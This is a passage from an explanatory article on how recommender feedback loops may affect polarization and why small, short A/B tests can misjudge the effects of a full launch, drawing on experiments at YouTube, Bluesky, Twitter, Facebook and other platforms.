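Luo and colleagues conclude that the boost worked as a forced experiment. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity material to estimate whether they liked it, and the clips provided the missing data. They show that recommendations increased most for categories popular with celebrity fans. The share of recommended videos that users went on to watch rose in almost every category, but showed no such pattern. If the clips had worked as advertising, users' interest should have grown most in the related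 categories.

So the system's estimate of users probably changed, but the data fit the celebrity explanation less well than the general one. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, and the users the system could in theory learn the most about did not differ significantly from the rest. Users' tastes or habits may also have changed, and someone who gets used to watching at 2 a.m. leaves a different record. The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds, as it implies a 93% rise in late-night use among people who saw a clip because of the boost.

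After the platform withdrew the change, the data from the campaign week stayed in users' histories, and the recommender kept learning from it. This is a problem for testing because engineers usually assume that ending a test puts its users back where they were. The measured outcome was time spent on videos, and the shift away from news suggests that such a loop can just as well reduce political exposure as increase it.

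### Evidence against a strong loop

The best direct test of whether recommendations change political attitudes found very little effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half got two recommendations from each side.

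The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Most estimated changes in opinion were indistinguishable from zero, in studies that could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage study, where the slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarization.

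The studies detected no difference between the effects of slanted and balanced recommendations on users' opinions. The average session lasted only 23 minutes, but that was long enough for a political video to have a measurable effect. The choice of first video shifted moderates' opinions by two or three times the smallest effect the studies could detect.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos instead of letting them choose. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again the researchers found no substantial polarization. They also examined real YouTube recommendations and found that extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones. In the taste model, this corresponds to a multiplier slightly below 1, which makes the feedback loop fade.

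Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure, effects on small vulnerable groups, or effects of YouTube's algorithm before it changed in 2019. The effect of long exposure depends on whether small shifts add up. Suppose each session moved opinion by 0.002, a tenth of the smallest detectable effect. After fifty sessions, the total would be 0.1 if nothing faded in between. If half of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.004. The experiments are consistent with either outcome, but given their results, the burden of proof is now on anyone who believes that recommendations radicalize people quickly.

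Researchers have often audited YouTube with automated accounts that click on whatever comes next, and several of these audits found that the recommendations drifted towards extreme videos. But studies of real browsing records found that people mostly reach extreme videos by other routes, such as subscriptions and links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows how these findings can both be true when people choose what to watch.

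One simulation had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user twenty videos that the ten most similar users had watched. When users picked at random from the twenty, extreme material built up. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to 17% at the twentieth.

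When users instead picked according to their preferences, the build-up disappeared. Centrists seldom chose a far-right video when it appeared among nineteen others, so the recommender recorded few such choices and offered fewer of those videos. Wherever they started, users watched no more extreme material than if they had chosen freely from the whole catalogue, and by that baseline the recommender reduced extreme viewing. An audit that clicks without regard to preferences leaves out the step where most people turn down extreme videos.

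Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their result to an "existence proof". It shows that a recommender can favour extreme videos without driving people to watch them, but it rests on a single set of parameters and doesn't establish that YouTube's recommender behaves this way. Two of their model's assumptions matter for polarization. The first is that users' tastes never change, which excludes the process that makes the taste model grow. The second is that users choose from a menu, as they do on YouTube's home page. In a scrolling feed, people read an insulting headline before they decide whether to ignore it, so they are exposed to posts they would never have picked. The paradox is therefore a strong reason to distrust audits that follow every link, but less reason to feel reassured about a social feed.

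### Simulation as a substitute for waiting

A company could simulate a year of feedback if a week-long test is too short and a year-long test would take too long. Fifty rounds of feedback take minutes on a computer and don't expose real users to the recommendations. Simulation can also reveal effects that don't appear in any single user's record. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, retraining the recommender at intervals on what the simulated customers bought. Each customer's purchases became more varied, while purchases as a whole became concentrated on fewer products. A team that averaged diversity over individual users would have reported an improvement and missed the concentration.

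Most simulation studies give every user the same rule for choosing. In the taste model, identical users end at 13.5% after fifty rounds. Suppose instead that half of the users move a fifth of the way towards the feed each round and the other half don't move. On average, users still move a tenth of the way, and the average taste after one round is still 5.1%. But after fifty rounds, half of the users are at 35.5% and half are at 5%. The average is about 20%, well above the 13.5% for identical users. Because polarization is a gap between people, a simulation with identical users can miss it completely even if it matches the first round's average exactly.

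In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested how well uniform choice rules fit real people. They simulated the choices of 2,461 MovieLens users for 2009 and 2010, one month at a time, using five recommenders and fourteen common rules, such as "take the top two recommendations" or "choose at random, favouring the top of the list". They then compared the results with the films those users had rated.

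No rule suited everyone. The rule that most often came closest to a user's mix of genres did so for at most 26% of users. The best combination of rule and recommender picked a film the user actually rated that month in only about 4% of months, though this is hard to do with nearly 14,000 films to choose from. The rule in that combination was also the worst at reproducing genres for at least a third of users, so a simulation that looks realistic by one measure may look poor by another.

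Giving each user the rule that fitted them best improved the match on genres only slightly (from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Ungruh and colleagues chose each user's rule using the same two years they tested it on, so the rules would probably do a little worse at forecasting.

Language models can make simulated users richer. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, a virtual copy of a platform in which engineers can swap one ranking rule for another and hold everything else fixed. It has separate modules for users, videos, encounters between them, and the platform's rules. A language model can write the users' personas, caption the videos, plan creators' campaigns and predict trends. More conventional code determines whether a simulated user keeps watching,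 by comparing the video's opening appeal with a threshold and the video's features with a list of fifty numbers that represents the user's preferences.

Those preferences drift as the user watches, and older experiences fade along a curve taken from psychological research on forgetting. This drift is the part of the twin that matters for polarization, and it is the hardest part to check. Developers can tune a twin until it reproduces familiar facts, such as a small minority of creators making most of the videos, but many rules for how tastes change would pass that check, including a rule that they never change. Reproducing polarization isn't enough either, because a simulator that polarized its users under every algorithm would also pass. Fluent personas can make the problem worse because they seem like real people even when the assumptions behind them are untested.

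A harder test is to predict the result of an experiment before seeing it. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this on a small scale. They measured how people clicked on random lists, fed those figures into their model, and simulated what would happen once the rankings began adapting to clicks. The simulation correctly identified the topics with the most extreme reading and most of the increases. This is the right kind of evidence, but the simulation predicted clicks on the same site with similar participants, so its success doesn't show that it could predict attitudes a year later. A company that wanted to rely on a digital twin could test it on a past experiment, such as the bedtime campaign, by giving it only the earlier data and checking whether it predicts that messages telling people to go to sleep would keep them up. Few experiments have tracked political attitudes over several months, so simulation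 is least trustworthy for predicting these attitudes, which is what companies would most like to use it for.

### Separate worlds on Bluesky

An alternative is to let the feedback loop run several times among real people. In an ordinary A/B test, clicks from both groups usually feed the same popularity counts, so the two versions don't develop separate histories. A trial on Bluesky keeps the histories separate. According to its registration, *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026), researchers from Cornell and the company Graze Social permanently assign each user of a trending-news feed to one of nine "worlds". Three worlds use a rule close to the feed's existing one. The other six divide a post's likes, replies and shares by the number of times the feed has displayed it. Three of those six use one amount of smoothing,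 and the other three use a different amount.

Smoothing limits the effect of a lucky start on a post's like rate. A post with one like from two views has a rate of 50%. If the average post's rate is 2%, adding ten imaginary views at that rate lowers the post's figure to 1.2 likes from 12 views, or 10%.

Early luck matters because it affects later rankings. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text on 250 Bluesky feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never featured ranked lower with the same text, by enough to move a post from fourth place to about fifth. The comparison was observational, so other differences between authors may explain part of the gap, but none of the 304 post and media features the study recorded did.

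Running each rule in three separate worlds shows how much the results vary by chance. If a post gets 1%, 5% and 9% of the exposure in three worlds with the same rule and similar users, the rule can't have caused the difference. An ordinary A/B test runs each version only once, so it can't separate a version's typical effect from the effect of chance early events. The researchers expect a trade-off, in which rules that spread attention more evenly also make it harder to predict which posts succeed.

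The ranking rules were due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026, and the trial as a whole continues until March 2027. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The registered outcomes cover engagement, the quality of the posts shown and how evenly attention is spread, but not hostility or political attitudes. The trial is better suited to studying popularity than slow changes in taste, because each world has about 1,000 users and posts drop out of the feed after 48 hours. The worlds also share one supply of posts, so news outlets can't adapt to the ranking rule in just one world.

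## Why a small live test can miss the effect of a full launch

The nine worlds in the Bluesky trial share one supply of posts, as do the two groups in an ordinary A/B test. So even a test with correct randomization and arithmetic can be a poor forecast of what happens once everyone has the new version.

### The assumption behind an A/B test

An A/B test predicts the result of a launch only if no user's outcome depends on which version other users have. Statisticians call such dependence interference. It isn't a concern in a trial of a headache pill, since one person's pill doesn't affect another person's headache. But vaccinated people also protect the unvaccinated, so comparing the two groups in a vaccine trial leaves out that protection.

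Social platforms are closer to the vaccine example because, as Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2017) point out in *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks*, they are designed so that one user's behaviour affects what others experience. In their model, people respond at each step to the version they were assigned and to what their friends did at the step before. After one step, a user's behaviour depends only on the user's own version. After two steps it also depends on friends' versions, after three on those of friends' friends, and eventually on those of everyone connected to the user, directly or indirectly. A longer test therefore gives this interference more time to spread.

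Imbens (2024), in *Interference and Complex Experiments*, warns that researchers can learn little from an experiment if the version each user sees may affect every other user in any way. They have to assume some limit, for example that influence stays within a town or a circle of friends.

### What a test on part of the platform measures

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the gap between a test and a launch. In simplified notation, let Y(version, platform) be the average outcome for users who have a given version on a given kind of platform. The full-launch effect compares a platform where everyone has the new version with one where everyone has the old:

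τ* = Y(new, all new) − Y(old, all old)

Each platform has had time to settle, so its creators, posts and users have adjusted to the version in force. In a test, a share ρ of users has the new version and the rest have the old one, and both groups live on the same mixed platform:

τ(ρ) = Y(new, mixed) − Y(old, mixed)

The bias is the difference between the two, τ(ρ) − τ*. It is zero if there is no interference or adaptation.

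Suppose a change adds 0.01 SD of hostility directly to the users who have it. Once everyone has it, creators discover that insults now earn more attention and write more of them, which adds another 0.05 SD to everybody. The full-launch effect is 0.06 SD. If creators adapt in proportion to the share of users on the new version, and both groups read the resulting posts equally, tests of different sizes give these results:

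| Share of users on the new version | Added hostility, new version | Added hostility, old version | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0105 SD | 0.0005 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 10% | 0.015 SD | 0.005 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 50% | 0.035 SD | 0.025 SD | 0.01 SD |

The bias is −0.05 SD in every row, but its source differs between tests. In the 1% test, creators have hardly reacted, so neither group has seen the posts that a launch would bring. In the 50% test, creators have adapted halfway, but both groups see the resulting posts, so comparing the groups subtracts out their effect. Recruiting more users would make the 0.01 estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

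Zheng and Zhao recommend moving to a 50/50 split before launch and checking whether the measured effect grows. This works for any adaptation that affects users of the new version more than users of the old one. Suppose the old version shows fewer of the creators' new insults, so that their full effect would be 0.05 SD for users of the new version and 0.02 SD for users of the old one. The measured effect is then 0.01 + 0.03ρ, where ρ is the share of users on the new version, so it rises from about 0.010 in the 1% test to 0.025 in the 50% test. Engineers who extrapolated this rise to 100% would predict 0.04 SD, but they would still miss the 0.02 SD that reaches both groups. Growth is easiest to detect for features that people use together, such as a multiplayer game, because a wider rollout gives each user more partners who have the feature too.

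Engineers could also track hostility among users still on the old version during the rollout. In the table, it rises by 0.025 SD by the time half of users have switched to the new version. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and an election or a war could easily cause a rise of that size.

Zheng and Zhao, of the gaming platform Roblox, describe two cases where results changed after launch. In the first, a new format for thumbnails (the preview pictures in a feed) had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launch phases, but analyses after each launch found a gain. They suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and that content favoured by the format then gained exposure and engagement. In the second, changes to ranking and training formulas brought small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

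These cases concern engagement, not polarization, and include no figures. Zheng and Zhao don't explain how they measured the effects after launch, so other changes on the platform may have contributed. The cases make it plausible that an effect can grow after launch, but they don't show how much a political effect would grow.

### How creators respond to attention

Creators can see how many people reply, but not which version of the algorithm their readers have. Suppose a columnist has 10,000 readers, and an insult draws replies from 0.2% of them under the old version and 0.4% under the new one. Before the test, an insult gets 20 replies. It gets 20.2 in a 1% test, a change no one would notice, and 40 after a full launch.

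In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) report a field experiment that tested how people react to such a change. It covered 4.9 million Twitter users who tweeted during about two weeks in September 2021. Twitter chose a random third of them and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16. These users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the rest. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority.

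In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%. Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated that one more like, retweet or reply would add 8.4 seconds of use on average, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1% of users. Extra attention also led people to write more tweets and to like more of other people's.

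The experiment measured how much people wrote, not whether they became more hostile. Still, its results suggest that the mix of posts could change even if no one's tone does. Suppose 10 of 100 authors are hostile and every author posts ten times a week, so 10% of posts are hostile. If a new version gives the hostile authors more attention and they post 20% more, the hostile share rises to 11.8%. If the other authors also lose attention and post 10% less, it rises to 12.9%.

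Clementson's November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a broader version of this argument. Clementson describes ranking by engagement as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, people who post learn what spreads, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. Experiments on individual users could then find little or no change in beliefs even as the supply of information gets worse for everyone. This is a real gap in those experiments, but they would also find little change if ranking did no harm, so the theory needs direct evidence that people adapt what they post.

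Politicians do not seem to raise topics more often because they get more engagement. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) examined more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and Donald Trump's impeachment received far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, but candidates wrote mostly about the issues that voters cared about. Even those who gained the most from divisive topics were no more likely to raise them. Ramaswamy and Bailey found that the gains shrink as a candidate returns to a divisive topic, and suggest that candidates also hold back because they have to answer to voters.

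This is a serious problem for any claim that all creators chase engagement, though it applies less well to people who earn their living from an online audience and never face an election. The study also covers topics rather than tone, and a candidate can insult opponents while discussing health care. The 0.05 SD in the invented case is therefore one of many possible values, and zero is another.

Adaptation also distorts tests that remove an algorithm. In a blog post, *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of an unnamed social media company recalls an internal report defending ranking. The company had turned ranking off for a small portion of users for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts. The report presented this as proof that ranking was good for them. The former employee objects that creators had spent years posting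 in bulk and relying on the algorithm to pick out their best work. Without ranking, the test users got all of those posts, but a platform that had never ranked posts might not have had so many.

The story is an anecdote without figures, but its logic is sound. A small test tends to favour whichever version creators are used to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that people with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and shared.

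### How posts and behaviour spread between users

A post that would stop spreading in a small test can keep spreading after a full launch. Suppose each person who sees a hostile post passes it on to an average of 0.8 more people under the old version of the algorithm and 1.2 under the new one. The people they reach may have either version. If a share ρ of users has the new version, each viewer leads to an average of r = 0.8 + 0.4ρ more viewers, and as long as r is below 1, one initial viewer produces an average total audience of 1/(1 − r).

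| Share of users on the new version | Further viewers per viewer | Total audience per initial viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.804 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50% or more | 1.00 or more | Grows until the post runs out of new people |

The post stays small when up to 25% of users have the new version, but spreads to much of the platform when more than 50% do. Comparing how often the two groups saw the post would show no difference at any percentage, because people don't choose whom to share with based on which version they have. The team would find that users of the new version share 50% more, and would probably count that as a success.

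Behaviour can spread between people, just as posts do. The best-known evidence comes from the US congressional elections of November 2010, when Facebook placed a message encouraging people to vote at the top of the feed. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of the adults in the experiment saw a "social" version of the message. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote and, through their friends, another 280,000. Only close friends, who interacted often on Facebook, had this influence.

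Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and checked the results against public voting records. They estimate that the experiment brought out about 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through close friends. Receiving the messages raised a person's chance of voting by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend assigned a banner at the top of the feed raised it by a further 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average.

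These estimates follow the same pattern as the invented case. If everyone received the messages, turnout would rise by 0.24 points directly and by 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 points through friends, or 0.74 in total. An A/B test would measure only the 0.24 points and miss about two-thirds of the effect. This would be true whether the test covered 1% of users or half of them, because randomization gives both groups the same average number of friends who received the messages.

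The 2012 figures are imprecise. The margin of error puts the direct effect between 0.03 and 0.44 points, and the effect was distinguishable from zero only after the researchers took past voting into account. The banner had a detectable influence on close friends, but stories in the feed about friends who had voted did not, and the feed is the part that a recommender ranks. The experiments are good evidence that an effect passed between friends can exceed the direct one, but weaker evidence that a change in ranking would spread this way. They also measured turnout, which is quite different from hostility.

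### How both versions learn from the same data

Engineers usually retrain both versions during a test, using data from all users. If the new version shows slightly more hostile posts, it collects more replies to them. The old version also learns from those replies and begins to show the comparison group more hostile posts. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), because each algorithm's performance depends partly on the data the other collects.

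In a hypothetical example based on their model, the number of hostile posts per 100 depends on both the version of the algorithm and the data it uses.

| | Trained on data from the old version's users | Trained on data from the new version's users |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 4 |
| New version | 2 | 5 |

After a full launch, users see 5 hostile posts per 100 instead of 1, an increase of 4. In a 50/50 test with shared data, each version learns from an even mixture of both versions' data. The new version shows 3.5 hostile posts per 100 and the old one 2.5, so the team measures an increase of only 1. In a 1% test, the new version shows 2.03 and the old one 1.03, so the measured increase is again 1.

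Brennan and colleagues found signs of such a leak in a large recommender that serves millions of people. A new version boosted recently published content in a group of countries that made up about a quarter of traffic. Among the countries that kept the old version, engagement with recent content rose more where people's interests overlapped more with those in the boosted countries. The boosted countries showed almost no such pattern, so the influence ran mainly from them to the others. Brennan and colleagues caution that comparing periods before and during the experiment isn't a rigorous test of the cause. The leaked preference was for new content, but a preference for hostile posts could leak through the same shared data.

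### Keeping the groups apart

Engineers can train each version only on data from its own users. This stops the old version from learning from the new version's data, but it leaves both with less data to learn from. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, a version trained on half the data learns half as much. In the example above, a 50/50 test would find 2.5 hostile posts under the new version and 0.5 under the old one, an increase of 2 instead of the true 4. A platform with billions of records might lose much less by halving them, but a version trained on data from 1% of users could be at a real disadvantage.

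If the groups differ in size, the smaller one suffers more. Engineers can avoid this by comparing two equal groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Zheng and Zhao warn that the infrastructure needed for large-scale separation can be prohibitively expensive. Separating the groups also doesn't stop creators and friends from dealing with both.

In cluster randomization, engineers divide the network into groups of people who interact a lot and give everyone in a group the same version of the algorithm. A user with the new version then has many friends who also have it, as would happen after a full launch. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that the method depends on there being many connections within clusters and few between them.

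*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's use of this method in many experiments. The company's engineers often run an ordinary A/B test alongside the clustered one. If the results differ, interference is the likely reason.

One such pair of tests ran for two weeks on Stories, Facebook's short-lived posts. The new design hid most emoji replies behind a single button, and viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies in both tests. In the ordinary test, the number of emoji replies creators received did not change significantly (+0.7%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points), because viewers with both designs were replying to the same creators. In the clustered test, that number fell 6.4%, and the share of creators who received any feedback fell 0.9%.

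Even the clustered test probably understated the effect. Every reply a viewer sends goes to a creator, so a full launch should reduce replies received by roughly 24% as well. The clusters contained only about 40% of the connections between users, and most of the interference from the other connections remained.

Larger clusters would contain more of the connections between people, but there would be fewer clusters to compare. Putting everyone in a single cluster would eliminate interference but leave no comparison group. Eckles and colleagues found in simulations that clustering usually reduced the total error even though it left fewer units to compare. The reduction was largest where friends form tight groups and strongly influence one another.

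Testing on whole areas can make results much less precise. In another Facebook experiment, engineers tested a version that moved job advertisements with few applicants up the list, giving it to whole commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. The measured effect on applications to jobs with no earlier applicants had a margin of error of 17.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary test. Halving the larger margin would take about four times as many zones, and there are fewer than 20,000 in the world.

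Clustered tests also work poorly for national politics, because a television commentator has followers in every cluster and writes the same posts for all of them. In the invented case, where the larger effect comes from creators who reach both groups equally, a clustered test would still measure only 0.01 SD.

To see how creators adapt, engineers can run a creator-side experiment, which randomizes creators instead of viewers, as the Twitter experiment did. If the new scoring applies to everything a columnist posts, the columnist gets the full 40 replies for an insult and has a reason to write another. Engineers can then compare what creators write under the old and new scoring.

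However, the two groups compete for the same places in the feed. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of this competition on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform, for an algorithm that places promoted videos. Half of the creators had the new scoring, but their videos got 56% of the exposures. The two groups' videos also reached different kinds of viewers, which further distorted the comparison.

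To find the true effect, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate worlds of equal size. They ran the creator-side experiment in one, used only the new algorithm in another, and used only the old algorithm in the third. On one outcome, the creator-side experiment showed a significant gain, but comparing the other two worlds showed a significant loss, so relying on the experiment would have led the platform to launch a worse algorithm.

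Splitting a platform into separate worlds is impractical for routine tests. Platforms run hundreds of tests at once, and if each had its own worlds, every world would have too few users. Creators would also reach fewer viewers, viewers would have less to choose from, and engineers would have to maintain several copies of the system. Even then, a small world may not behave like a large platform.

Zhan and colleagues therefore developed a correction for ordinary creator-side tests. They model which video wins each place and how the viewer responds, then calculate what would happen if all creators had the new scoring or all had the old. The results were close to those from the separate worlds on all three outcomes they examined. But the calculation uses the videos creators made during the test, so it can't predict what they would make after months under new incentives.

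In a **staggered regional launch**, a company releases a change in some countries first and compares them with countries that don't have it yet. Local politicians, newspapers and commentators in the early countries then write for an audience that all has the new version, so for them this design comes closer to a full launch than any other here. If hostility rises by 0.08 SD in the early countries and 0.03 SD in the others, the estimated effect is 0.05 SD.

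There are few countries to compare, and each has its own scandals and elections. Suppose hostility in a typical country would drift up or down by 0.10 SD during the study even with no change to the recommender. With ten early countries and thirty waiting, the margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, larger than the full-launch effect in the invented case. The leak that Brennan and colleagues found is also a problem, especially for countries that share a language. By the time researchers detect any harm, whole countries have already been exposed to it.

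Engineers sometimes switch an entire market back and forth between two versions instead of splitting users into two groups at the same time. But creators who learn in one week that insults get more views will still know it the next week, when the other version is running.

### When adaptation weakens an effect

A launch can also have a smaller effect than the test suggested. In the Twitter experiment, for example, the boost worked only by lifting some people's tweets above others'. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that if Twitter had multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of the feed would have stayed the same and nobody would have gained.

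In the Facebook jobs experiment, the ordinary test overstated the main result for a similar reason. It found a 71.8% increase in applications to jobs that had no earlier applicants, while the test by commuting zone found 49.7%. Once someone with the new version applied for such a job, later applications to it from the comparison group no longer counted, which made the gap between the groups wider than the true effect.

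Insulting posts may compete in the same way. One insulting post stands out in a calm feed, but a feed has room for only so many, and readers may tire of them or block the people who post them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such negative feedback can shrink or even reverse an effect. They still expect experiments on individual users to understate the effects of social media in most cases, because the treatment and control groups both use a platform that the same algorithm has shaped. Zheng and Zhao likewise expect small tests to favour the old version.

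That expectation is reasonable where people imitate or encourage one another, as the voters did, but less so where they compete for something scarce, as in the jobs and Weixin experiments. Hostile posts may provoke hostile replies and inspire imitators, but they also compete with each other for attention. Only measurement can show which effect matters more, and none of the company experiments described here measured hostility both in a small test and after a full launch.

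If creators' adaptation reduced hostility by 0.03 SD instead of adding 0.05 SD, a full launch of the hypothetical change would lower hostility by 0.02 SD overall. The 1% test would still show an increase of 0.01 SD, the same result as when the full launch raised hostility by 0.06 SD.

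## Short tests and effects that do not reverse

Even a test with no interference between users has to end, and most tests end soon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants said experiments typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organizations found that most last two weeks or less.

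The timing of an effect can mislead engineers in three ways. The effect may build up so slowly that the test ends before much of it has appeared. It may come from novelty and fade as users get used to the change. Or it may persist after its cause is gone (hysteresis), so engineers who switch a feature off learn little about what it did while it was on.

### Effects that grow and effects that wear off

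Workshop participants said that when a social platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users has a half-life of about a month. In other words, half of the eventual effect has appeared after a month. If an effect rises quickly at first and then levels off, as Google found for changes in the number of adverts, the share that has appeared after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life in days.

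| Half-life | After 1 week | After 7 weeks | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 month | 15% | 68% | 100% |
| 1 year | 1% | 9% | 50% |

A one-week test would therefore catch about a seventh of the effect on daily use. The half-life of an effect on polarization is unknown. If it were a year, a change that eventually added 0.10 SD of hostility would have added about 0.001 SD after a week.

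Slow effects can also come from changes in which users stay. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) gives a mathematical example in which a new algorithm improves both recommendation quality and user numbers during an A/B test, then permanently lowers them. The test covers a single period, but the effects of users leaving or staying compound over later periods. Suppose a platform has 900 moderate users and 100 strong partisans, and a new version drives away 1% of the moderates each month. The partisan share rises from 10% to 10.1% after one month and 13.8% after three years. The recommender then learns from a more partisan group of users, even though no one has changed their mind.

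Novelty can make a short test overstate a change's lasting effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft application that showed some users a full page about its latest changes the first time they opened it after an update. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but by the end of the third week the difference was no longer significant. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test of a new search feature on about 1.3 million WeChat users, in which the gain in search days per week rose sharply for two weeks and then settled slightly lower.

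A divisive feed could produce both a novelty effect and a slow change in attitudes. People who suddenly see more insults may argue back for a week and then learn to scroll past. Their replies would fall back to normal even if their view of the other party kept getting worse. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects, which helps with measuring replies but not with detecting the slow change in attitudes.

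A short test is usually a fair guide to whether a change will raise or lower usage of a company's product. Most workshop participants thought long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones, and suspected that published reversals get attention because they are interesting. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

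However, participants named changes to content quality signals as one of the exceptions, and those changes are the closest to moving hostile posts up or down. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases in which early and late results differed:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added a badging feature | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora changed its number of adverts | Effects measured at two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |
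| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

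In the last three cases, a feed or stream of notifications with more junk did better at first and worse later. Most of the impact of Facebook's ranking change came from turning off the terms that pushed down clickbait and "adsfarm" content. These cases suggest that a company can have a commercial reason to distrust its early numbers when a change affects quality. However, clickbait is not the same as hostility, and none of these results concerns political attitudes.

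Companies usually deal with this problem by extrapolating from short tests. The simplest method is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor learned from past experiments. The right factor would have been about 0.36 for Pinterest's feature and could have been more than 2 for Pandora's adverts, so engineers have to learn it from experiments on similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn good factors even for engagement. To learn one for polarization, a company would also have to survey users' attitudes early and late in each experiment.

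### When removing the cause leaves the effect

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate hysteresis with the language-learning app Duolingo. Suppose researchers ask a random half of its long-time users to stop for a week, then test everyone's fluency. The two groups would do about equally well, but this wouldn't mean that years of lessons had taught them nothing. If users had learned 1,500 words in three years, and a week's break cost them 15 words compared with those who carried on, the experiment would measure only 1% of the app's effect.

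An effect can outlast its cause only if something preserves it. On a social platform, that could be a user's opinions, the list of accounts they follow or, as in the bedtime campaign, the recommender's record of the user. Luo and colleagues explain that campaign with a model in which the recommender has an "inaction zone", meaning it changes its policy only when new evidence is strong enough to justify an update. The boosted clips produced enough evidence to cause an update, and ending the boost did not undo it.

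Removing something can also have short-term effects of its own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight. A careless reader of a two-week trial of quitting would conclude that smoking is good for people.

One weakness of the Duolingo comparison is that everyone already knows lessons teach people words. When an experiment removes a feature and finds no change, the feature may have had a lasting effect or no effect at all. Political feelings may also be less durable than vocabulary. If people need daily outrage to stay angry, a few weeks without it should calm them down, and a removal test would detect that. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a null result from a removal test as proof that a feature is harmless, but it doesn't show that the feature does harm. To test for harm, researchers need to add the feature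 for people who don't have it.

### X's algorithm switched on and off

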